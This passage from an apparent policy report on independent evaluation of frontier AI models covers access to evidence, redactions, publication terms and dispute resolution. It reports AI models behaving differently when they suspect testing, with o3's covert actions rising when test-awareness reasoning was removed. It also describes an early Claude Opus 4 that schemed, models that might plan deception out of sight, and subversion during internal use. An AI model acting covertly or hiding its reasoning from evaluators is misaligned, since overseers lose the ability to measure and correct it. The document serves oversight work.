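In the invented hacking case, the evaluator could read the records, so it discovered that all 120 of the developer's attempts had come from outside the network. If the developer had shared only the score, the evaluator might have taken those attempts as evidence about attacks using stolen passwords too. A promise to share the first assessment is therefore of little use unless it specifies which parts will be shared.

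The table lists the material roughly in order of depth, starting with what anyone can read. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

| Material | Error it can expose | Main reasons to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | A conclusion that doesn't follow from the stated evidence | None |
| Unredacted report | Weak evidence behind a redaction | Trade secrets, public safety |
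| Raw results and transcripts | Wrong scores, cheating, broken tools | Privacy, dangerous content |
| Test code and prompts | A test that doesn't measure the danger | Tests that leak stop working |
| Discarded runs and internal dissent | Selective reporting | Legal privilege, loss of frankness |
| The model and its checkpoints | Weak elicitation, evaluation awareness | Theft, trade secrets |
| Staff | Facts that nobody wrote down or that managers got wrong | Confidentiality, staff time |

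### What each kind of material can reveal

The critics of Anthropic's decision about chemical and biological risk could tell from public documents alone that it relied on a handful of experts, but they could not tell whether the model would have scored higher with more tokens.

A report without redactions can still leave out most of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no specific redactions to judge, but the section under review relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including its internal tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR partly made up for this with a draft of Anthropic's internal review and written answers to its questions.

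Raw results and transcripts let the second evaluator check whether the scores are right. OpenAI had to read many of the transcripts to discover that its automatic grader had wrongly failed Claude. But there may be far too many to read. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, and that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A small team given a million transcripts and a week to read them has less access than it appears to have. It can at least read a random sample, as long as it draws the sample itself.

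An evaluator who has the test code and prompts can look for faults that affect every run. For example, a simulated tool that rejects correct commands will make a model look less capable in all the transcripts, and a reader who doesn't know how the tool should behave may blame the model. METR could find faults in the staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had supplied the questions as well as the results.

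Discarding runs can hide a model's capabilities even when nobody is lying. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a simulated network on each attempt. It will fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the developer runs five batches of 20 attempts, decides after seeing the results that four batches had technical problems, and reports only the batch with the fewest successes, there is about a 48% chance that the reported batch contains none. An evaluator given all 100 attempts would see about ten successes. Some of the discarded batches may have had real technical problems, so the evaluator also needs to know why the developer rejected each one and whether it decided before or after seeing the score.

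Internal dissent is useful because colleagues who objected to the first assessment knew the system well, so their objections give an outsider a list of possible weaknesses to check. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR its own stress-testing team's critique of the sabotage report, so METR did not have to find every weak point itself.

Access to the model lets the evaluator try better elicitation, but how much that helps depends on the kind of access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes experiments in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a comparison with a different starting rate, inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send prompts and read replies could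 not have run either experiment, and would have underestimated how often the model acts covertly when it isn't thinking about tests.

The second evaluator may need more than the model's written reasoning. Anthropic found evaluation awareness in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5% where the model had written nothing about it, compared with 0.8% where it had. To check such figures, an outsider needs the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it produces an answer.

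Even with checkpoints and activations, an evaluator can't see how the company uses the model. Apollo Research notes that many risks depend on whether the developer's monitors cover every place where the model runs, and on how people respond to a warning. An evaluator has to learn this from records and from staff, who can also correct the records. Anthropic's wrong answer about training pressure in 2025 came from miscommunication inside the company, so an evaluator who talked only to the people who gave the answer might never have found the mistake.

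### How US drug regulators use a company's data

Drug regulation in the United States is a well-established model for giving a second evaluator the evidence behind a first assessment. A company that wants to sell a new drug runs the trials, analyses them and argues that the drug is safe and effective. It must also send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) data on the individual patients, and the full case forms for those who died during a trial or left it because of a harmful event. FDA statisticians rerun the main analysis and try others. For example, they might count patients who dropped out as treatment failures to see whether the drug still appears to work.

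The FDA reanalyzes a trial's data without repeating the trial. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be to rescore the developer's transcripts and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. METR reanalyzed its own data in this way for GPT-5.6 Sol and got three time-horizon figures, depending on how it counted cheating.

The FDA also learns about trials that a company would rather not disclose, because companies normally have to tell it about a trial before they start. In 2008 Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues compared the agency's files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. According to the FDA, 38 of the 74 trials (51%) had positive results. In the journals, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, because companies had left most of the others unpublished or presented them more favorably. A doctor who read every published article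 could not have noticed this. If developers had to register AI tests before running them, a second evaluator would have the same advantage as the FDA, and this would be easier than asking a developer afterwards for everything it had discarded.

Deep access can also produce false alarms. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, read individual case forms from a large trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and concluded that the trial's staff had mishandled cases in ways that mostly favoured the drug. The FDA then had the manufacturer pay researchers at Duke University to reclassify the events. In 2013 they got nearly the same result as the original trial, and the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug. Anyone who searches thousands of records for mistakes will find some, and it takes a systematic recount to tell whether they change the result.

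The analogy has limits. The law requires drug companies to submit their data in a standard format, and the FDA can inspect hospitals to check the data against the original records. AI developers mostly share data voluntarily, in their own formats. Regulators also may not always need patient-level data, since European regulators relied mainly on companies' own analyses for decades and only began a pilot with raw trial data in 2022.

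### How much access is enough?

More access doesn't always produce a better audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was, then measured how well it did three tasks.

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the model's outputs already show how it treats people, and the auditor only needs enough of them.

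In the second job, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different question. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many they saw. They did better when they could also see the score behind each answer, and better still when they could see two of the model's three internal layers. Presumably a consistent set of internal numbers is much harder to fake than a yes-or-no answer.

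The third job was to detect lies told by four language models. Goyal and colleagues measured success by the probability that the auditor would rate a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the auditor had | Success at detecting lies |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
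| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A developer that refuses to reveal everything inside its model could therefore offer one layer without reducing the auditors' success much, at least on this task. But the average success of auditors with the most data and access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on. On one new kind, more access made them worse, probably because they had learned details specific to the lies in their training. An evaluator with deep access and a lie detector that works well on known lies could easily be too confident.

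Two of the three experiments used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the language models were much smaller than frontier systems. The researchers also knew the right answers, which they needed to train the auditors. They studied only access to the inside of the model. They say their method could extend to documents and logs, but nobody has measured how much an interview or an internal critique helps. METR's experience with Anthropic suggests it can help a lot. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier auditing game in which a team with the model's weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team with only ordinary outside access missed.

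In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit should give. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Evaluators at those levels will still have to trust some of what the company tells them, so it would help readers if every report stated its level.

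Apollo, writing with AVERI, proposes a simpler rule called access parity. If the developer's own evaluators used a certain kind of access, outside evaluators should get something equivalent unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo stands to benefit from wider access, but the rule suits second evaluations well, because someone with weaker tools than the first assessor can seldom show that the first assessor was wrong. However, if the developer's own team never looked at the model's activations, the rule wouldn't entitle outsiders to see them, even though outsiders might most need to look there. The second evaluator should therefore be able to ask for more access than the first assessor used, if it gives a reason.

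### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In early 2026, each company participating in the *Frontier Risk Report* gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. The arrangements of late 2026 mainly add direct access to training records and contact with the people who produced them.

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had much less freedom. According to Goyal and colleagues, they could investigate only seven questions that the two sides had agreed on beforehand, and could not query the main model involved. An investigator who can't query the model can read what it did but can't test an explanation by running the model again under different circumstances.

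Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that its new arrangement aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. The six people from METR have company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

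| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | A handful, at least one of them internal only |
| Records | Roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams | Relevant training data, test results, flagged behaviour, records of changes to training | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
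| Staff | Encouraged to share information | Approved in advance by OpenAI | Approved in advance by OpenAI |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold items for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on any further request |

The exclusion of architecture matters because one item on METR's 2025 checklist, whether the model could plan a deception without leaving a trace, depends partly on it. If Anthropic changed the architecture so that the model could do more of its thinking out of sight, even an evaluator who read every transcript might not notice. Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators can also work for its competitors, but Clubic reports that the company will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes really justify it. METR could reasonably ask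 Anthropic to apply that exception to any change that lets the model do more of its thinking out of sight.

METR's terms at OpenAI are narrower. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as offering METR samples from the relevant checkpoints, records of training and test runs, and monitoring records, all for a single training run. In October METR had proposed that an evaluator should ideally have roughly the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal.

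Researchers criticised OpenAI most for its rules on talking to staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio reports that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to staff.

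OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can request a formal statement from the company about anything they learn informally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers this procedure in its section on employee discussions and attestation. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that mattered most for the safety claims under test.

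Ahmad's argument is a fair defence of limits on models and data, since Apollo is testing four claims about subversion and doesn't need every file in the company to do that. But the argument doesn't justify the rule about employees who contact the evaluator themselves. A second evaluator needs to hear from an employee who thinks the first assessment left out an awkward result, and that employee will probably stay silent if the company has to know about the conversation. The evaluator can request interviews, but that doesn't help if it doesn't know whom to ask for.

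Transluce has a similar problem because it is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations but will see only "selected" tests. If OpenAI selects them, a good result is weak evidence about the rest. OpenAI could give Transluce a complete list with a sentence on each test and let it choose some at random. Sharing the list would reveal almost nothing sensitive.

In September Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that, and Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. The contrast with Anthropic holds only for METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrow investigations with whatever access Anthropic decides to give. Anthropic starts new partners on limited terms until they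 have shown they can keep secrets. If OpenAI deepens its relationships as it expects to, the two companies' terms could be more similar in a year.

### Reasons for withholding material

Security is the best reason for keeping some material away from outsiders. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could run it without safeguards, and transcripts of successful biology tests could help an attacker directly. Small evaluators may be easier to steal from than large developers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but they might have if METR had been storing a developer's unreleased checkpoints.

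The evaluator seldom needs its own copy of the weights. It can run its tests on the developer's machines, either on site or through the kind of secure remote connection that Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine. This protects the developer's secrets, but if the evaluator types its private test questions into a laptop that the developer supplied, the developer could in principle read them and train the next model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both sides' secrets need protection for this reason. A team working on site could keep some of its tests elsewhere and run them only on the released model, but the results would come too late to stop the release.

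Trade secrets are harder, because the same fact can be commercially valuable and important for safety. A person familiar with the negotiations over evaluators told Reuters that this was a key sticking point, according to NDTV. For example, competitors would want to know how a company rewards its model during training, but an evaluator needs that information to judge whether training encouraged deception. One solution, which Apollo Research recommends for training internals, is for the evaluator to read the details and publish only the conclusion. It also suggests that evaluators who work with many developers can build expertise that no single developer has reason to acquire. Developers fear leaks from those same evaluators. Since an evaluator can't unlearn what it has read, temporarily barring its staff from joining a competitor afterwards is probably better protection than hiding the training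 details.

Privacy mainly affects records of real use. Customers may have given a chatbot medical details or business plans, and they never agreed to let a third party read them. But a model's rare failures will eventually show up in real use, so excluding all customer data greatly weakens any claim that the model has never misbehaved in practice. The developer's staff could search the records using the evaluator's rules, remove names and other identifying details, and hand over the suspicious cases. The evaluator would have to trust the staff to run the search properly, though it could check by having them plant a few invented cases in the records and seeing whether the search found them.

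Legal privilege protects confidential communication between a company and its lawyers. If a company shows a privileged memo to an outsider, it may lose the right to withhold the memo in court. This is a real concern for OpenAI, which the state of California sued in the week of its November announcement. According to ITPro, California's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company facing such a lawsuit will send more of its internal investigations through lawyers, and evaluators may then be unable to read the most honest account of an incident.

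In US law, though, privilege covers the communication and not the facts in it. The logs of what an agent did don't become privileged because a lawyer has read them, and an engineer can still describe what happened. A second evaluator can therefore accept that it won't see the lawyers' memo and still insist on the logs. It can also ask for a list of the withheld documents and the reason for withholding each one, as the parties to a lawsuit provide. If the list included 40 privileged documents about a test that the system card describes as routine, the evaluator would know to ask more about that test.

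Employees who expect outsiders to read their internal criticism may tone it down or stop writing it, which would make the developer's own assessment worse. The developer could reasonably give the evaluator the substance of each objection and management's answer without naming the objector, although in a small team everyone may recognise the author anyway.

### When another evaluator made the first assessment

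If an outside group tested the model first, the second evaluator needs material from both that group and the developer, and the developer usually controls access to all of it. The first group has normally promised to keep the developer's information confidential, so it can't share or discuss its files without permission. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, Anthropic let it speak to Apollo, which had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had disclosed in the model's system card that Apollo advised against releasing that version because of how readily it schemed. Apollo knew its own tests best, which mattered because METR had to judge the finished model and some of Apollo's findings might no longer have applied after further training.

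Anthropic could have refused that permission. The open letter on embedded evaluators asks companies to embed several organisations and let them share how their conclusions differ, which would make such exchanges normal. These exchanges would be especially useful at OpenAI, where Apollo's and METR's work may overlap, as long as each organisation records its results before comparing them.

By contrast, under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic. This protects Anthropic's secrets, and it may also stop the embedded team's opinion from influencing colleagues who are reviewing a risk report. But those colleagues could spend weeks on a question that the embedded team has already answered. If the two teams reached the same conclusion separately, that would be better evidence than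 one team's opinion, though not as good as agreement between two organisations with different training and funding.

### Who should keep the first evaluator's files

The first evaluator's working files include its settings, code, transcripts, discarded runs and notes on which requests the developer refused. Somebody has to keep them in a form that a second evaluator can use, and each obvious candidate has a drawback. The developer already knows most of the secrets in the files, but it could discard transcripts that embarrass it. The first evaluator understands the files best, but it might hide its own mistakes to protect its reputation. A government institute or accreditation body has less at stake, but every additional copy increases the risk of theft.

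One way round this is to separate keeping the files from deciding who may see them. The arrangement below is only a suggestion, and nobody has tried it on AI evaluations:

1. Before the first evaluation starts, the developer agrees in the contract that any properly appointed second evaluator may see the files.
2. When the work ends, the first evaluator stores the files. The most sensitive ones can stay on the developer's premises.
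3. The first evaluator sends an outside body an index of the files and a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The code doesn't reveal the contents.
4. When someone appoints a second evaluator, the outside body tells whoever holds the files to release them. The developer may object to particular items in writing, and the second evaluator sees the list of objections.

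Suppose the index lists 60 test runs, but the folder on the developer's premises contains only 58. The second evaluator would know which two were missing. If someone had cut an awkward paragraph from a transcript, its hash would no longer match the recorded one. These checks can't show that the files were complete when the first evaluator indexed them, so the second evaluator should still ask the people who ran the tests whether they left anything out.

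The first step, getting the developer's consent before anyone has tested the model, matters most because the developer doesn't yet know whether the files will contain anything embarrassing. Auditors in the United States, by contrast, have to ask for the client's consent when a new firm takes over, and the client can refuse when it has the most to hide.

The first evaluator also has private tests that it hopes to use on the next model. It could release the transcripts of the tests it has already used, keep the unused ones private, and offer to run a few of those while the second evaluator watches. The second evaluator won't need many of them, since it will learn more from tests the first evaluator didn't design.

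## What may the second evaluator publish, and what follows a disagreement?

Even an evaluator that has seen every file is of little use to outsiders if the developer can stop it from publishing. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and a favourable report from an evaluator that always publishes lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to 2.4%.

Now suppose the developer can suppress reports, which makes opinion shopping easy. The table assumes that the evaluators' errors are independent.

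| What the developer can do | Dangerous systems with a favourable report, out of 100 | Safe systems with one, out of 900 | Chance of danger after a favourable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the evaluator always publishes | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Pick from two evaluators' reports | 36 | 891 | 3.9% |
| Pick from five evaluators' reports | 67 | 900 | 7.0% |
| Rewrite any conclusion | 100 | 900 | 10% |

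In the last row every system gets a favourable report, so readers learn nothing from it.

If the developer hires only one evaluator and doesn't change the text, a published favourable report is as informative as before. The harm comes from withholding unfavourable reports. Of the 1,000 reviews, 170 are unfavourable, and 80 of those 170 systems (47%) are dangerous. Readers who knew a review had taken place and saw no report would be right to worry. But if the reviews were secret, and another 1,000 systems were never reviewed, readers would see no report on 1,170 systems, of which only 15% are dangerous. Announcing a review before it starts therefore protects readers with little effort, even if the developer keeps its veto.

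### The dispute over editorial control

METR disclosed at the top of its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. In September, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

The terms offered in private negotiations were less generous, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in October. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators. The parties had also discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once.

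Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

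Reuters relied on anonymous sources for its account of the talks, but it had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such a clause can give the developer a veto over publication, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential.

### The terms that followed

The agreements made public since then differ widely, even between evaluators at the same company.

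| Evaluator and developer | What it may publish | What the developer may remove | What it may say about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without approval | Narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged information and some details of architecture | It may publicly question them |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Only what Anthropic approves | Anything, by withholding approval | Not disclosed |
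| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How they affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Results on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

SecureBio's terms belong to the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers. NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving it more freedom to publish after its current review. An evaluator has the most reason to please Anthropic at this stage, because the company might respond to a critical report by blocking its publication and refusing to move the evaluator to the next tier.

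Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two weeks during training. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring logs. If the logs no longer existed and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer said.

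A good reason to require confirmation is that employees can misremember events or pass on rumours. But the company confirming the accusation is also the one accused. A third option would be to let Apollo publish an unconfirmed account, labelled as such, if two employees gave it separately.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If that model deceived its users in tests and the released models did not, Transluce could publish an accurate and reassuring report about the released ones. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would know about the deception, because it gets the unredacted findings. Transluce says it may disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it says this when discussing redactions, so it's unclear whether such a disclosure could hint at a problem in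 an internal model.

Transluce can also appeal a redaction to the committee, whose members don't run the company day to day. OpenAI's published protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods", which in computer security give a company time to fix a flaw before anyone describes it publicly. Such a delay protects the public if it has a fixed end, but if the developer can keep extending it, the developer can block publication indefinitely.

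### Why developers want redactions

Anthropic cites security and trade secrets as reasons for withholding safety information from the public, and developers give similar reasons for withholding it from evaluators. The two reasons can overlap. When METR estimated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, the company removed much of the explanation for the acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

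This argument is stronger in AI than in most industries, because publishing the evidence of a danger could add to the danger. But Anthropic also profits from keeping the same facts from its competitors, so readers can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. And McCandlish's reason applies only to the causes of the acceleration, so it wouldn't justify hiding the acceleration's size, which METR was able to publish.

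### What a notice about redactions can repair

METR did that work under broader redaction terms than its embedded team has, and McCandlish described the two projects as separate. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with such a notice. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

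A notice like this stops readers from assuming that the published evidence is all the evidence. If the published arguments look too weak for the conclusion, readers know that METR may have had stronger ones. The notice also discourages frivolous redactions, because the developer knows that the evaluator will mention them.

However, others can't check the reasoning when the evidence is redacted. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. An outside expert would be most useful for that kind of evidence. For example, Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Readers can learn that METR found no clear bottleneck, but they can't check whether it missed one. McCandlish accepted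 that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Redaction notices work best when evaluators include them in every report. If evaluators mention redactions only when they object to them, a report with no notice could mean either that the developer removed nothing important or that the evaluator wasn't allowed to object. METR included a notice in its *Frontier Risk Report*, stating that, except where noted, none of the participating companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

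### Pressure that no contract mentions

An evaluator may also soften a report that it is free to publish. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. According to Reuters, the investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that in some drafting, editing and redaction decisions they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Publishing the developer's comments on the draft, with the evaluator's response to each, would at least show readers which changes of emphasis came from the company.

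### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

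Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders described a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter and denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

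Nobody outside OpenAI can decide between these accounts, because the company has not published the details of the alleged breach. Mowshowitz largely sides with the researchers in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, but concedes that OpenAI may have legal or ethical reasons for withholding the details. Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far. About six weeks later, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR, though with a narrower scope than METR had proposed.

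The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. An engineer who has seen a colleague lose his job, apparently for talking to an evaluator, and doesn't know what the colleague did wrong will probably say less to the next evaluator. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The rules for Apollo now do some of that, but they also require OpenAI to be involved when an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo. A written rule that protects specified disclosures to an evaluator, even if the employee turns out to be mistaken, would address the fear more directly.

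### Working out what the disagreement is about

A second evaluator that can publish freely will sometimes contradict the first assessor. They may differ over facts, methods, the threshold for danger, or a judgement on which reasonable experts disagree. It is worth identifying the cause before arguing further, because new tests help resolve only some of these disagreements.

METR and Anthropic had such a disagreement in November 2026. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two, but it was less definite in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's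 leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both sides put the acceleration close to twofold, so they hardly disagree about the facts. A dispute over method would concern which indicator to use and which earlier period to compare it with, and the two sides could examine it by repeating the calculation with each choice.

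Most of the disagreement is about the threshold. METR's later estimate of how much faster capabilities were advancing ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. With so much uncertainty, more data might not soon show whether the true figure is above or below two. Whether the threshold counts as crossed then depends on how the developer treats uncertainty, which it should decide before it sees the result. It could say, for instance, that it will treat a threshold as crossed unless it is 90% confident that it has not been.

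The remaining question is how to present the estimate. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", which seems right because the private estimate was so close to two. The publication terms worked here because they let METR tell the public that Anthropic had expressed less certainty in its confidential text than in its published one.

### Correcting facts without editing conclusions

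The first assessor should see a draft of the report, since it will spot factual errors that the second evaluator can't, but it shouldn't be able to bargain over the conclusion. One way to allow corrections without bargaining is to accept only written comments that each identify a sentence, the alleged error and the evidence for it. The second evaluator decides what to change and publishes the list of changes with the report.

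METR has preserved its original criticism in another way, by publishing its original and updated reviews together, with an appendix explaining how they differ. Otherwise readers would not have known about the faults that Anthropic corrected.

If the two sides still disagree, they can publish both views in a form that lets readers compare them. English civil courts offer a useful example, where a judge can order the opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement listing where they agree, where they disagree, and their reasons. For a model evaluation, a two-page joint statement would be more useful than a long report and a long rebuttal that address different questions.

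### Appointing a third assessor

When the dispute is over facts or methods, a third assessor can run the test that would distinguish the two explanations. In breast screening, only disputed cases go to an arbiter, which saves expert time. Neither side should choose the third assessor alone. The assessor should get the disputed question and the evidence, and form a provisional view before learning which side said what.

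Disagreements between two safety evaluators could be handled partly like disputes over the final accounts in a company sale. If the buyer's and seller's accountants disagree, the disputed items often go to an independent accounting firm under the sale contract, and its answer must fall between the two sides' figures. Limiting a third safety assessor to the disputed items would keep the work short. However, the third assessor should not have to stay within the range of the first two assessments, because both may have underestimated the danger.

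A third opinion is less useful when the disagreement is about judgement. A two-to-one majority doesn't make a risk acceptable, particularly if the two evaluators who agree trained at the same organisation. The third assessor can still help by explaining what would have to be true for each side to be right. Whoever is responsible for the decision then has to make it openly.

### Who may deploy in the meantime

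Resolving a dispute can take weeks, and the developer needs to know whether it may release the model in the meantime. With the invented error rates, if the first assessor says "safe" and the second says "dangerous", the chance that the model is dangerous is about 16%. If waiting would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile whenever the harm would be more than about six times as bad as the delay. Almost any short delay is worthwhile when the risk is catastrophic, but a long delay may not be when the only concern is a small risk of embarrassing answers.

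The contract can set the default according to how much harm a mistake would do. The developer might go ahead with uses that neither assessor considers dangerous, and hold back the disputed ability until the third assessor reports. In every case, the developer should wait to publish the weights. The default also has to cover internal use, since a developer can postpone a public release and still run thousands of agents inside the company. A time limit on the third assessment would prevent either side from winning by delay.

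### Qualified opinions and disclaimers

Company auditors have standard ways to report a partial disagreement. International Standard on Auditing 705 distinguishes accounts that are wrong from accounts the auditor could not check. It also requires the auditor to judge whether the problem is "pervasive", meaning roughly that it affects the accounts as a whole.

| Problem | Serious but limited | Serious and pervasive |
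|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts except for a stated problem. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion. The auditor has to explain the reason in either case, so a company can't get a clean report by blocking access to information.

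AI evaluators could use the same categories for safety claims. Apollo is testing whether OpenAI's models have ever attempted subversion during internal use. If OpenAI withheld the records of one small team, Apollo could support a claim that they haven't, except for that team. If OpenAI withheld most of the records, Apollo should disclaim an opinion, even if the rest showed no attempts. At present, an evaluator in that position might write that it "found no evidence" of subversion, which many readers would find reassuring.

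These categories don't cover redactions. An auditor issues a disclaimer because it could not see the evidence, whereas METR had seen the evidence about Anthropic's acceleration but could not show it to readers. An evaluation report therefore needs to state separately what the evaluator could not examine and what it could not publish.

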